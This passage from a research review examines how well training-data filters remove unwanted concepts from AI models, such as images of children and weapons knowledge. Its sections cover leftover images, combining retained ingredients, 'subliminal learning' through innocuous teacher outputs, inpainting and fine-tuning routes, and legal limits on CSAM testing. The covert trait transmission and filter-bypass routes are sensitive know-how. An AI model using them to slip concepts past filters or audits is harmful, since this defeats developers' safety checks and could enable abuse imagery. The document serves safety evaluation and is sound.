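Random sampling works for children because they appear in a sizable share of images. If only one image in a million showed the concept, then by the query budget formula an auditor would have to label about three million images to be likely to find even one, and far more to measure a miss rate. The auditor can concentrate on images that a detector scores as borderline, but would then miss any examples it scores as clearly safe.

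In most places, an auditor cannot lawfully collect and label illegal images, so developers use matching instead. Software computes a short fingerprint of an image, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that authorities have already identified. Creţu and colleagues note that the creators of LAION-5B used hash matching and keyword searches to remove abuse images before releasing the dataset.

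In 2023 David Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, found links to abuse images of children that the first filters had missed in the published LAION-5B dataset. LAION, the nonprofit that compiled it, withdrew the dataset and in 2024 released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing links that matched lists from child-safety organizations. This cleaning could not show how many unidentified images remained, because matching gives no miss rate for images that aren't on any list.

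### How many leftovers are enough

Whether 9,800 leftover images matter depends on how many a model needs to learn the concept. The closest available evidence is *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025), which studies how many training images a model needs before it can imitate a particular person's face or artist's style. The paper calls this number the imitation threshold.

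The direct way to find how many images a model needs to learn a person's likeness would be to train many copies of the model, each on a different number of images of that person, and note when the person becomes recognizable. The researchers estimate that this could cost $10 million for one concept, so they used existing models and compared people and artists who appeared in the training data at different frequencies.

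The researchers assembled four sets of 400 concepts each: celebrities, politicians, classical art styles and modern art styles. To count how often each concept appeared, they searched the training captions for its name and used a recognition model to check whether the image showed that person or style. On average, only 60% of the images whose captions mentioned a concept showed it. They then generated 1,000 images of each concept and scored how closely these resembled the training images. They ranked the concepts by frequency and used a statistical method called change detection to find the frequency at which the average score jumped.

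Across four models, the estimated threshold ranged from 208 images for modern art styles in Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 626 for celebrities in an older model trained on 400 million images. To check these estimates, the researchers asked 15 people to rate generated pictures of 40 celebrities. The ratings agreed with the threshold for 82.5% of the celebrities, and an art expert's ratings agreed for 95% of the 20 styles tested.

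The estimates depend heavily on the method. The 2024 version of *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues) put the threshold for classical art styles in Stable Diffusion 1.1 at 112 images, while the 2025 version put it at 304 for the same model. The researchers changed how they scored resemblance for the 2025 version, and the newer figure is an average over 1,000 random subsets of the concepts.

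The method also requires three assumptions:

- Concepts of the same kind are interchangeable, so that a politician with 300 images shows how well the model would have drawn another politician with 300 images.
- Nothing else that affects imitation varies along with the number of images.
- Every image of a concept contributes equally to learning it.

The 2025 paper reports tests that support all three. But Verma and colleagues wrote in 2024 that "not all images are created equal", and some of their cases show why. The model drew one celebrity poorly even though she appeared in 706 images, well above the threshold. She was alone in only six of them. Politicians had about twice as many solo pictures as celebrities, which may be why their thresholds were lower.

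An auditor who searches captions for a filtered concept could also undercount its images by missing alternate spellings. The actor Thandiwe Newton seemed to have only 172 training images, yet Stable Diffusion 1.1 drew her recognizably. The researchers then found another 12,177 images under the spelling "Thandie Newton".

The filter missed an estimated 9,800 images of children in CC3M and 519,000 in LAION-Face, which are 14 times and about 740 times the upper end of the threshold range, 700 images. But that threshold is for named people and may not apply to a category as broad as "child". To draw a particular politician, a model must connect a new name with one face, and pictures of other people help only a little. Children share a great deal with adults, including the basic shape of a face and the way clothes hang, and a model can learn all of that from the images of adults that the filter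 kept. A broad category might therefore need fewer examples than a named person.

A model might also need more images to learn the concept of a child than to learn one politician, because children vary much more than photographs of one politician do, and the leftover images have poor captions for learning the concept. The filter removed every image whose caption contained any of its 556 terms for children, so no leftover image has such a caption. A model could learn from these images what children look like, but it would need another way to connect that appearance with the word "child", such as a text encoder already trained on other data.

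The threshold is still a rough guide to scale. If a few hundred images can be enough for one face, a developer shouldn't dismiss a few hundred leftovers as negligible. But an audit can rarely rule out that many. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 200 images of children remained in LAION-Face, the auditor would need to find no misses among about 61,000 images of children. At the rate children appear in the dataset, that means labeling more than half a million images by hand.

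### Fragments inside retained documents

In text datasets, the concept can remain inside documents that the filter correctly keeps. A long news article about a war may contain two sentences on how a disease spreads. If the concept is defined at the level of "medical documents", both the filter and the human labeler will mark the article as not medical, and the audit will record no error even though the sentences stay in the data. GPT-2 learned its French from similar fragments, such as an English sentence that ends with a French quotation.

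Rathi and Radford argue that filters should work on tokens. They compared a token filter with a document filter on models of 521 million parameters, with cutoffs that made each filter remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of ability on medical text, the models trained on token-filtered data kept more ability on biology.

Their classifiers' scores show how an audit of whole documents can mislead. On web pages, the document classifier had an F1 score of 0.941 and the token classifier had 0.894. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of the concept's examples that the classifier finds. The document score ignores medical passages in documents labeled nonmedical. The two scores are also measured against different sets of labels, so a developer can't use them to decide which filter leaves less of the concept behind. To compare the filters, the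 audit should estimate how many of the concept's tokens each one leaves, using token-level prevalence and miss rate.

Millions of tokens are hard to label by hand, so Rathi and Radford derived their labels from another language model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features that often correspond to recognizable subjects. They found 600 features related to medicine and labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated at least one, so that all of a phrase such as "insert the catheter" would count as medical. These labels also contain mistakes, which make a filter's measured miss rate less accurate.

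### Wrong labels and stricter cutoffs

To find out how much mistakes matter, Rathi and Radford made their filter worse on purpose. The token classifier agreed with the labels 89% of the time. They flipped a random share r of its decisions, which gives an error rate of

1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a),

where a is the original accuracy of 0.89. Flipping one decision in ten, for example, raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. They then trained models on the resulting data. The first few added errors did the most damage, and further errors mattered less once the filter was already poor. Improving a good filter may therefore bring a larger gain than the change in its accuracy suggests.

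A developer with a mediocre classifier can compensate by lowering the cutoff, so that the filter removes anything slightly suspicious. This removes nearly all of the forget domain and a large part of the retain domain. Rathi and Radford found that larger models could recover much of their lost performance in the retain domain from the remaining text, while staying poor at medicine, the forget domain. Aggressive filtering still made the models somewhat worse at everything. The largest model in this experiment had 521 million parameters, so the trade-off for commercial models is uncertain.

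The choice of unit also affects how much poor training labels reduce a filter's accuracy. Classifiers trained on sentence or document labels, then used to filter single tokens, did only slightly worse than one trained on token labels. In another test, the researchers trained a large classifier on the output of a small, weak one. The large token classifier was more accurate than the small one that labeled its training data, but the large document classifier was less accurate.

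Flipping decisions at random is a mild test, however, because it spreads the errors over the whole subject, whereas a real filter may miss the same kind of material every time. A classifier that doesn't recognize one branch of medicine could leave that branch intact in the data and still have a low miss rate overall. An auditor should therefore report misses by subtopic as well as overall. For images of children, useful categories would include age, whether the image is a drawing or a photograph, and whether the face is visible.

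### From a count to a capability

In the two datasets filtered by Creţu and colleagues, the number of images the filter missed was only loosely related to what a model could do. About 53 times as many images of children remained in LAION-Face as in CC3M, yet the query budget for a child wearing glasses fell only from 12 images to 9. LAION-Face is also larger and has noisier captions, which may have affected the comparison. Both datasets may have kept far more images of children than a model needs, in which case even a large reduction would have changed little.

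The count also gives every missed image the same weight. A portrait of a child probably teaches a model more than a photograph with a child in a distant crowd, but a filter is more likely to miss the child in the crowd. Creţu and colleagues suggest studying which images contribute to the unwanted ability, so that developers can improve detection of those images. Until someone does, we can't tell how much 10,000 missed images would teach a model. The effect also depends on the model, and Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently large ones might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples a filter misses.

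Some of the text that builds a capability may not belong to the filtered concept. Rathi and Radford trained their classifier to recognize medical knowledge, but they wanted to remove any text that makes a model better at medicine. A passage on statistics or chemistry could help a model reason about drug doses without mentioning medicine, and a labeler would correctly mark it as unrelated. The count of leftovers would therefore exclude such text, and a filter with a miss rate of zero could still leave it in the training data.

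## Finding other ways the concept can enter the model

Even a perfect filter leaves several ways for a concept to enter the model. The model can learn from helpful text outside the filtered concept, combine things it learned separately, inherit abilities from components or teacher models trained on other data, work out a missing fact from hints, learn the concept in a later stage of training, or receive it from the user. An evaluator has to check each route separately, because a check that reveals one can easily miss the others.

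### Combining what remains

Text-to-image models often draw things that appeared in none of their training images, but unpredictably. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 for animals in unusual colors. The model recolored lizards and goldfish, but for pandas it changed the background or lighting instead.

To learn why, the group trained small diffusion models on drawings of objects with three properties: shape (circle or triangle), color (red or blue) and size (large or small). The 5,000 training images showed only four of the eight possible combinations: large red circles and the three that differ from them in one property. The researchers then asked the model to generate the other four. They gave it a three-digit code instead of a caption, so no text encoder could affect the result.

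The model learned to draw the missing kinds in order of "concept distance", the number of properties in which an object differs from the nearest kind in the training data. After about 20 passes over the data, it could draw objects at distance one, such as a large blue triangle. Its ability to draw the small blue triangle, at distance two, appeared abruptly at around 40 passes.

The group explains this jump by multiplication. A small blue triangle is correct only if its shape, color and size are all correct, so one weak ability holds back the whole. Suppose a model has a probability p of learning each of n separate abilities at any one step. The probability that it has learned all of them by step t is

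[1 − (1 − p)^t]^n.

If p is 5%, the model has a 64% chance of having learned any one ability by step 20, but only a 26% chance of having learned all three. By step 60, these chances are 95% and 87%. The ability to combine all three therefore lags behind the individual abilities and then catches up quickly, so a test on a partly trained model may miss an ability that would appear with a little more training.

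Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their findings directly to large commercial models. They saw a similar but less tidy order when they repeated the experiment with photographs of faces, varying gender, hair color and smiling.

Later work shows that a model's ability to produce unseen pairings depends greatly on the pairings it has seen. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models on colored shapes and held the total number of images fixed. Showing a wider variety of pairings improved performance on unseen ones, while showing more images of the same pairings brought no consistent gain. When each shape appeared with about two colors, the models got roughly 40% of unseen pairings right. With six or more colors per shape, they got all of them right. But models that had seen three-quarters of the pairings of shape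 and number drew the right shape for only 10% of the unseen ones. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) reports that accuracy on unseen combinations falls as researchers hold out more of them, especially for the spatial relations between objects.

These results suggest that removing only the unwanted combination is a weak defense. A web dataset with one pairing deleted still contains both concepts in many other pairings, and models combine concepts best under those conditions. Removing one of the concepts entirely should work better, because models are poor at going beyond the range of their training data. Sethi and colleagues trained models on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels. The models could draw circles with radii up to 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above.

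A model may still extrapolate slightly beyond its training data. For example, a model trained on images of 18-year-olds might generate a 15-year-old more easily than a toddler. This could partly explain why the children generated by Creţu and colleagues' filtered models looked so much older than those generated by the unfiltered models. However, the images that the filter missed could also explain this result, particularly if many of them showed teenagers.

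### Choosing which ingredient to remove

Creţu and colleagues split the US legal definition of child sexual abuse material into two elements, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct, and argue that a developer must remove at least one from the training data. Removing either also removes the illegal images, since they contain both.

How much filtering a concept harms the model's other abilities depends on what else appears alongside that concept. Creţu's group prompted its models 50 times each for a woman, a mother and a playground. The model trained on LAION-Face with children filtered out had more trouble drawing playgrounds. The filtered CC3M model did not, perhaps because more than half of CC3M's images contain no people and enough playground images remained after filtering. The filtered models could still draw women and mothers, but had more trouble making them young.

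*GLIDE* (2021) describes how OpenAI filtered the training data for a version of its GLIDE image generator intended for public release. The developers removed every image of a person they could detect, along with images of violent objects and some hate symbols, from a dataset of several hundred million images. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on the rest and tried prompts designed to get around the filter, but never obtained a recognizable human.

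This is good evidence that the removal of a broad ingredient can hold up against prompting, at least in a model that is small by current standards. The removal also made the model far less useful, and not only because it could not draw people. The developers trained another model of the same size, with the same settings, on the full dataset. It was much better at unusual combinations, such as a hedgehog using a calculator, and it drew orange triangles and recycling symbols more faithfully, although the filter had not targeted either. The developers suspect that the filtered dataset was too small. To separate that effect from the loss of people, they would have needed to train a third model on a random sample of the full dataset, the same size as the filtered one.

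*Pristine Models* (Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off on CC12M, a public set of about 12 million captioned images. The team removed 11 categories, including weapons, children and copyrighted characters, which made up about 38% of the data. When prompts asked for a restricted concept, the filtered model produced it for 5.87% of them, compared with 56.42% for a model trained on all the data. At those average rates, the query budget rises from 4 images to 50. The filtered model also followed harmless prompts less well, scoring 79.3 on a standard benchmark, compared with 84.2 for the unfiltered model.

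The 5.87% could come from images that the filter missed, from the model combining other concepts, or from mistakes in judging the outputs. A Qwen vision-language model both labeled the training data and judged the outputs, so it might miss the same kinds of examples in both.

To check whether a model can build the filtered concept by combining ingredients left in the data, an evaluator can first measure how often it draws each ingredient correctly. If it succeeds 90% of the time with one and 80% with the other, it should draw both together about 72% of the time, provided the two succeed or fail independently. The evaluator then requests harmless pairings of similar ingredients that are known never to appear together in the data. A rate near 72% would suggest that the model can combine ingredients without having seen them paired. Sethi and colleagues found that properties mostly did fail independently,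 with one exception: asking for an object outside the usual area of the canvas cut accuracy on its size from nearly 100% to 8.9%.

The evaluator should also describe the concept without naming it, since a model may be able to generate all of the concept's parts without having learned its name. Sundara Rajan and colleagues tried this on models trained only on dogs and their relatives, using descriptions such as a small red beetle with black spots for a ladybug. One such model produced the described object for 2.8% of prompts, compared with 32.3% for its unfiltered counterpart. The descriptions helped little, but dogs share few parts with a beetle. Descriptions may work better on a model trained on adults but not children, because children and adults have much more in common.

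### Components and captions from elsewhere

If a developer filters images but reuses an existing text encoder, that encoder may already have learned about the filtered concept. It can give the concept's name an embedding close to those of things that stayed in the data. The denoising network can then partly use that embedding, even though it never trained on the word. Okawa and colleagues used three-digit codes, which ruled out this help, so their experiments may understate what a complete image generator can combine.

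OpenAI tested a different outside component, the CLIP model, with a filtered version of GLIDE. CLIP scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, and its public version was trained on unfiltered data. The developers put the filtered GLIDE into a public program that uses CLIP to steer each picture toward the prompt during generation. Together, the two models produced some recognizable facial expressions and some hateful imagery, which shows that a claim about a model may not hold for a larger system that contains it.

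However, the filtered model itself contributed little, since the same CLIP model produced images of about the same quality when paired with another publicly available generator. OpenAI also trained a CLIP model on filtered data to release alongside GLIDE.

Captions written by another model can bring in outside knowledge. Many developers replace poor web captions with such descriptions, as Sundara Rajan and colleagues did for one of their datasets with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A captioning model trained on the filtered concept may use its name for a retained image that only resembles it. It may also describe parts and textures in enough detail for the image model to assemble the concept from a description. A search of only the original captions would miss this, so the search should cover the final captions.

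The evaluator should list every other pretrained component and the data it was trained on. Replacing one component at a time with a version trained on filtered data, while keeping the same prompts and starting noise, shows how much that component contributes. A simpler test for the autoencoder is to compress and reconstruct pictures of a harmless concept that the filter removed. If the pictures come back intact, the autoencoder does not prevent the model from drawing the concept.

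### Teacher models and synthetic data

Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. If the teacher learned from unfiltered data, its output may discuss the filtered concept openly, and the developer can filter that output like any other text. Less obviously, the teacher may pass something on through text that never mentions it.

Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard replies that contain anything but numbers, then fine-tune a student model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it outputs "cat" more often than before.

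Subliminal learning can also affect generated images. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, fine-tuned a student language model on numbers generated by a teacher model that loved cats. They then substituted the student for the text encoder of the image generator Qwen-Image, changing nothing else. For the prompt "My favorite cute creature", the share of pictures showing a cat rose by 8.9 percentage points. Students whose teachers loved a color or an art style had almost no effect on the pictures. Students of a teacher that hated cats also increased the share of cat pictures, so they mostly picked up the topic rather than the teacher's opinion of it.

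Researchers disagree about how easily this happens outside such experiments. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned models with LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters. The effect depended on the add-on's size and vanished when they trained every parameter. It also depended on the introductory instructions in the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when those instructions matched the ones used in training, but in only 12.9% without them. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9%.

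Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect after training every parameter of a small model. They also found a much weaker effect between models with different starting parameters, training data, sizes and architectures. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than every comparison student taught by an unbiased teacher, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When they differed in both starting parameters and the order of their training data, only 19% of students passed that test, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Numbers may be unusually poor at transmitting traits between different models. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites an experiment by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which ordinary prose transmitted a trait from one architecture to another.

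A student can also learn directly from the probabilities a teacher assigns to each possible next token. Tang and colleagues had students continue ordinary passages, discarded any text that mentioned the animal, and trained the students to match the teacher's probabilities for the rest. The students still acquired the preference, though an auditor who read only the training text would have found nothing suspicious. Excluding 43 animal names from the calculation sharply reduced this effect but did not eliminate it when teacher and student came from the same model.

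The main limit of this evidence for concept filtering is that the students already knew what cats and wolves were, and acquired only a tendency to mention or draw them. Amjith and colleagues cite work in which a student also learned to predict the outputs of a small random network, but that is much simpler than learning virology through lists of numbers. O'Brien and colleagues cite some evidence against such transfer, an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which students that learned from a teacher on filtered data lost an unwanted capability. Those models had at most 500 million parameters.

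The concept can enter through other models that wrote, captioned, labeled or scored training data. A developer can check for this by recording every such model and testing each one for the concept. If one has it, the developer can train two small models on filtered output, one using output from that model and the other using output from a similar model without the concept. If the two small models then differed when tested for the concept, that would show that filtering the output was not enough.

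### Inference from scattered hints

A language model may also reconstruct a fact that no training document states. Treutlein and colleagues studied this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) because censored knowledge might survive as hints scattered across many documents. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a language model on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code. The model could then say that the city was Paris and answer other questions about it, although no training example named it. In other experiments, a model trained on individual coin flips could say whether the coin was biased, and a model trained on a function's inputs and outputs could write down its definition.

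These models made the inference without seeing the examples in the prompt and without writing out any reasoning. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns. The training data was also much tidier than a web crawl, with many examples that all pointed to the same hidden fact.

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models provide some evidence about what happens with ordinary text. Most other scientific text stayed in their training data, yet the models scored at chance on the removed biology when they had to rate each answer separately. So at 6.9 billion parameters, they had reconstructed little that this test could detect. A larger model that reasons at length before answering might do better, because it can derive a missing step when asked, even if it never drew the inference during training.

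An evaluator can test whether a model infers a filtered fact from hints by inventing a harmless fact and writing many documents that each hint at it. After removing any document that states the fact outright, the evaluator trains one model with the hints and another without them, then asks both about the fact. Repeating this at several model sizes would show whether a small model's result is likely to hold for a large one. For real subject matter, the evaluator should include questions that take several steps and let the model reason in writing, since short recall questions could miss knowledge the model can work out.

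### Later stages of training

Pretraining is often followed by stages that use smaller, more carefully chosen datasets. Filtering only the pretraining data can leave the concept in these later datasets, where specialist documents may be more common. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also filtered the data for their final training phase. They did not then train the models as chat assistants, so their results don't cover the conversations, human ratings and model-written examples that commercial developers add at that stage.

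Even data meant to strengthen the filter can have the opposite effect. The same researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers with false information, hoping that a model trained on them would be harder to teach the real facts. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect the models had become familiar enough with biological language to guess better on multiple-choice questions.

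A developer should run the same filter and audit on each stage's data, including synthetic documents and human feedback, and save a copy of the model after each stage. Testing the copies in order shows the stage at which an ability first appears. The false documents show why a jump in the score needs checking. If the model improves only when it can compare answer choices, it may have learned test-taking strategies rather than the subject.

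### Material supplied by the user

Users can put the missing information in the prompt. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well on O'Brien and colleagues' 1,000-question biology test when the prompt included the source abstract.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstract. The two safeguards complement each other because filtering keeps knowledge out of the model and circuit breaking interferes with the model's use of that knowledge. But when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstract, every defense they tested failed, including filtering combined with circuit breaking.

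O'Brien and colleagues themselves point out that this may matter less than it seems, because a person who can find the right document, alone or with a search tool, could read it without the model's help. The test's design supports this point, since the questions were supposed to be trivial for a nonexpert who had the abstract. On these questions, the model saves its user little more than some reading.

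The reply is less convincing when the material is long, highly technical or spread over hundreds of papers, because someone might find all of it and still be unable to understand it or put it together. To measure what the model adds, an evaluator could give the same harmless but difficult documents to three groups: people working alone, people with the filtered model and people with its unfiltered twin. The reply would hold for that task if the group with the filtered model did no better than the people working alone. If that group did as well as the one with the unfiltered twin, filtering would have given little protection against anyone who had the documents.

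A developer of a closed-weight model can also benefit from the model's ability to use supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting a filtered model to a database of sensitive research only for trusted users, who could then use the knowledge without the developer training it into the model. Nobody could enforce this restriction for an open-weight model, because users can connect it to any documents they like.

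The reply is weakest for images. The model adds a great deal there, because someone who has a photograph usually can't paint a realistic new version by hand. The filtered GLIDE couldn't draw people, but a user could give it a picture of a person and have it replace part of the picture according to a prompt, which is called inpainting. Its developers flagged the potential for misuse. Creţu and colleagues found that filtering made no significant difference once they had fine-tuned a model on a few photographs of a particular child.

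*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) trained a model on 120 of 160 combinations of colored digits on colored backgrounds, then gave it one picture of a held-out combination and asked for varied new pictures of that combination. An evaluator could do the same with a harmless filtered concept, comparing the filtered model's success with and without the reference picture. If the product lets users upload or edit images, its developer should test it with those features turned on.

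## Choosing a stand-in when the concept cannot lawfully or safely be generated

The simplest way to test whether a model can still produce a filtered concept is to ask for it and look at the result. For child sexual abuse material, anyone who succeeded would be committing a crime in most countries. For weapons knowledge, the test itself is hazardous, because a thorough set of questions with correct answers could help someone build a weapon. Evaluators therefore test a harmless stand-in concept and infer from the result what the model could do with the real one.

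### What the law allows

The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* (November 2025) states that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test whether a model can produce child abuse images. They therefore cannot verify that their safeguards work.

The government announced a remedy that month, and its legal basis is now section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since June 29, 2026. The section lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorized testers a defense to certain offences, including making indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography and creating intimate images of adults without their consent. The offences also include possessing written advice on abusing children, which matters for tests of language models. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord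 Davies detailing government amendments*, cites advice on grooming techniques as an example of what testers could look for.

Section 111 creates only a power to provide this defense. It does not protect anyone who runs the direct test until Parliament has approved the regulations and the Secretary of State has then authorized that tester. The Act does not name any testers, but the UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) mentions AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images, as possible testers. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, expects the government to authorize only a small number of organizations. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have published the regulations or named a tester.

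The regulations may attach conditions to an authorization, require testers to pay fees, and make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. The government has also promised to set up a group of experts to help design safeguards against leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing.

Fine-tuning a model to test whether it can generate abuse images might also break the law. The Act makes it an offence to adapt or possess a model for generating such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. According to the UK Government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the offence targets offenders, not AI developers, and the testing defence could allow approved organisations to possess these models.

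*How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports that, as of September 2025, the United States had no federal protection for people who test whether models can generate such material. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its own law, but testers there could still face federal charges. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, proposed that Congress pass a narrow safe harbor that would shield companies from prosecution for these tests. She would limit it to a company's employees and contractors to stop offenders from posing as testers. The Justice Department could instead publish a promise not to prosecute, as it did for good-faith security researchers in 2022, but a later administration could withdraw it.

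The *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill, would offer limited liability protection to encourage companies to find and remove abuse images in training data, according to congress.wiki's summary. That would make it easier to audit a dataset, but not to test the trained model.

A 2011 EU directive sets minimum rules for national criminal laws on child abuse images, including realistic artificial ones. Because it applies to conduct "without right", member states can provide a defense for scientific work, so a tester has to check the law of each country involved. Testers also have to check national laws outside the EU. Gullon-Scott (2026) argues in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that British law would not support an American court's ruling on AI-generated abuse images.

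### A child wearing glasses

Creţu and colleagues filtered children out of the training data and used a child wearing glasses as the stand-in for a child in sexually explicit conduct. They explain that glasses, like nudity, can change how recognizable a person is and whether a viewer takes that person for a child. Glasses raise no ethical concerns. They counted any eyewear as glasses, including sunglasses, goggles and monocles.

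The stand-in therefore has the same structure as the real target, combining a filtered ingredient with one that remains in the data. The group assumed that training data would contain glasses just as real training data would contain nudity. That assumption suits a developer who removes only images of children. If the developer also removed sexual images, glasses would be much more common in the remaining data than nudity, and the test would overstate the model's remaining ability to produce the target concept.

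Glasses are also much easier to define than sexually explicit conduct. Offenders may want a particular age, pose, level of realism or real child, and the basic stand-in ignores all of these. Images of a 17-year-old in ski goggles and a toddler in spectacles both count as successes, although the group did ask raters to estimate each child's age and say whether the image looked photographic. Creţu told Koltermann that researchers need better stand-ins "that model adversarial intents" while still allowing ethical and legal testing.

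The unfiltered twin also has an advantage on the stand-in that it would lack on the real target, which makes the filter look more effective than it is. Ordinary datasets contain photographs of children wearing glasses, so the twin could learn the stand-in directly. It would have far fewer direct examples of the real target, since developers usually try to remove illegal images even from data they otherwise leave unfiltered.

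The images that the filter missed have the opposite effect. If one in twenty of the missed children wore glasses, the filtered LAION-Face data would still contain about 26,000 direct examples of the stand-in, and the filtered model would not need to combine the two ingredients. An evaluator could address both problems by removing images of children wearing glasses from both models' training data. Each model would then have to combine them, as it would for the real target.

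### Stand-ins for dangerous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues used the question set WMDP-Bio, where WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Answering its questions mostly requires recall, while building a weapon also requires planning, laboratory skill and the ability to work out why a step failed. A model could answer every question and still be little help with those other tasks.

A low score is more informative if someone would need the tested facts to do the harmful work. It still covers only the topics in the questions, so a developer who designed a filter around those topics could get a low score while leaving other dangerous material in the data. An evaluator can guard against this by writing a second set of questions and keeping it private until the developer has finished filtering.

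Rathi and Radford chose medicine as their stand-in. It is safe to test in full and overlaps with biology much as knowledge of biological weapons does, but it is far more common in web text than any weapons specialty. Suppose a dataset has a billion documents, of which a tenth are about medicine and one in a million is about the dangerous specialty. A filter that misses 5% of each would leave five million medical documents but only 50 on the specialty. A test on medicine would then understate how well filtering would work on the specialty.

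A stand-in as broad as medicine could also make filtering look more effective than it would be for a narrow specialty. No model could work out all of medicine from the biology left in the training data, but a narrow specialty might be only a few steps beyond ordinary science, and a capable model could infer those steps.

Medicine is also useful only for testing a filtering *method*. If a developer has removed weapons research from a model's training data but kept medical text, the model will do well on medical questions whether or not the filter worked. To test a finished model, the stand-in must depend on something its developer filtered out. A child wearing glasses would work for a model trained without images of children. It would not test the filter used for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which removed sexual images but kept images of children and glasses.

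Maiwald and colleagues could test protein models on the filtered subject itself, viral proteins, because the tasks were harmless. Filling in a hidden amino acid does not create a virus. Their test is closer to the filtered subject than a medical exam is to weapons knowledge, but the evaluator still has to argue that performance on these tasks predicts performance on harmful ones.

### Matching the stand-in to the target

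A good stand-in resembles the unwanted concept in structure, in how often it appears in the training data, and in how hard it is for the unfiltered twin model to generate. People must also be able to judge reliably whether an output shows the stand-in. The table gives the likely error when one of these conditions isn't met.

| Problem with the stand-in | Likely error |
|---|---|
| It is a single concept, while the target combines several | The filter looks too effective, because the model may still be able to assemble the target from parts |
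| More examples of it remain in the data | The filter looks too weak |
| Fewer examples of it remain in the data | The filter looks too effective |
| It is so easy that both models nearly always succeed | The filter looks too weak |
| It is so hard that both models nearly always fail | A filter that did nothing can look effective |
| Judges overlook correct outputs | The filter looks too effective |
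| Judges accept things that only resemble it | The filter looks too weak |

Even a well-matched stand-in cannot supply a query budget for the real target. Let a be the probability that a model draws the filtered ingredient correctly and b the probability that it adds the other one. If the two are independent, the success rate is a × b. When filtering lowers a from a₀ to a₁ and leaves b unchanged, the success rate falls by the factor

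(a₁ × b) / (a₀ × b) = a₁ / a₀.

The second ingredient cancels out, so this factor should be the same for the stand-in and the target. The query budget still depends on b.

Suppose that filtering reduces the chance of drawing a child from 90% to 30%, and that the unfiltered and filtered models both add glasses correctly 80% of the time. Their success rates would be 72% and 24%, with query budgets of 3 and 11 images. If both models could draw the second element of the real target only 8% of the time, the rates would be 7.2% and 2.4%, and the budgets 41 and 124 images. Filtering cuts the success rate to a third in both cases, but the stand-in's budget of 11 images would underestimate the effort needed for the real target.

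An evaluator should report both models' success rates on the stand-in, but apply only the ratio between them to the concept that cannot be generated. This ratio will be wrong if filtering also affects the second ingredient. Removing images of children also removes other things that often appear beside them, so the evaluator should measure how well each model draws the second ingredient alone.

### When success or failure is informative

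If the stand-in is at least as hard to generate as the unwanted concept, the model's success rate on the stand-in is a lower bound on its success rate on the unwanted concept. A high rate then means the model can still produce the unwanted concept, but a low rate is inconclusive. If the stand-in is at least as easy, its success rate is an upper bound, so a low rate means the model rarely succeeds at producing the unwanted concept, while a high rate is inconclusive. The evaluator should argue for one of these relationships before running the test, since it is tempting afterward to choose whichever supports the preferred conclusion.

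For example, an evaluator might ask a model whose training data was filtered to remove images of children for a child in a beekeeping suit. Beekeeping suits are rare in ordinary photographs and hide most of the body. Success would be strong evidence that the filter did not remove the model's ability to draw children, and would show that it can combine them with something unusual. If the model fails, it may have had trouble with the suit rather than the child.

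A child wearing glasses is probably easier to generate than the real target, since glasses are common and cover only a small part of the face. Creţu and colleagues' success therefore does not prove that their models could have produced abuse images, but it does disprove a narrower claim on which child filtering depends, that a model trained on the filtered data can no longer draw a child. Someone defending the filter would then have to argue that the model could not add the sexual content.

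Repeated failures to generate the stand-in would have been reassuring only if the researchers had searched for methods as hard as an offender would. Offenders share guides to making abuse images, according to a UK Government factsheet, whereas nobody has spent years refining ways to make a model draw children in glasses. Offenders' methods may therefore be better than those an evaluator invents for a harmless concept.

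### Using several stand-ins and testing the ingredients

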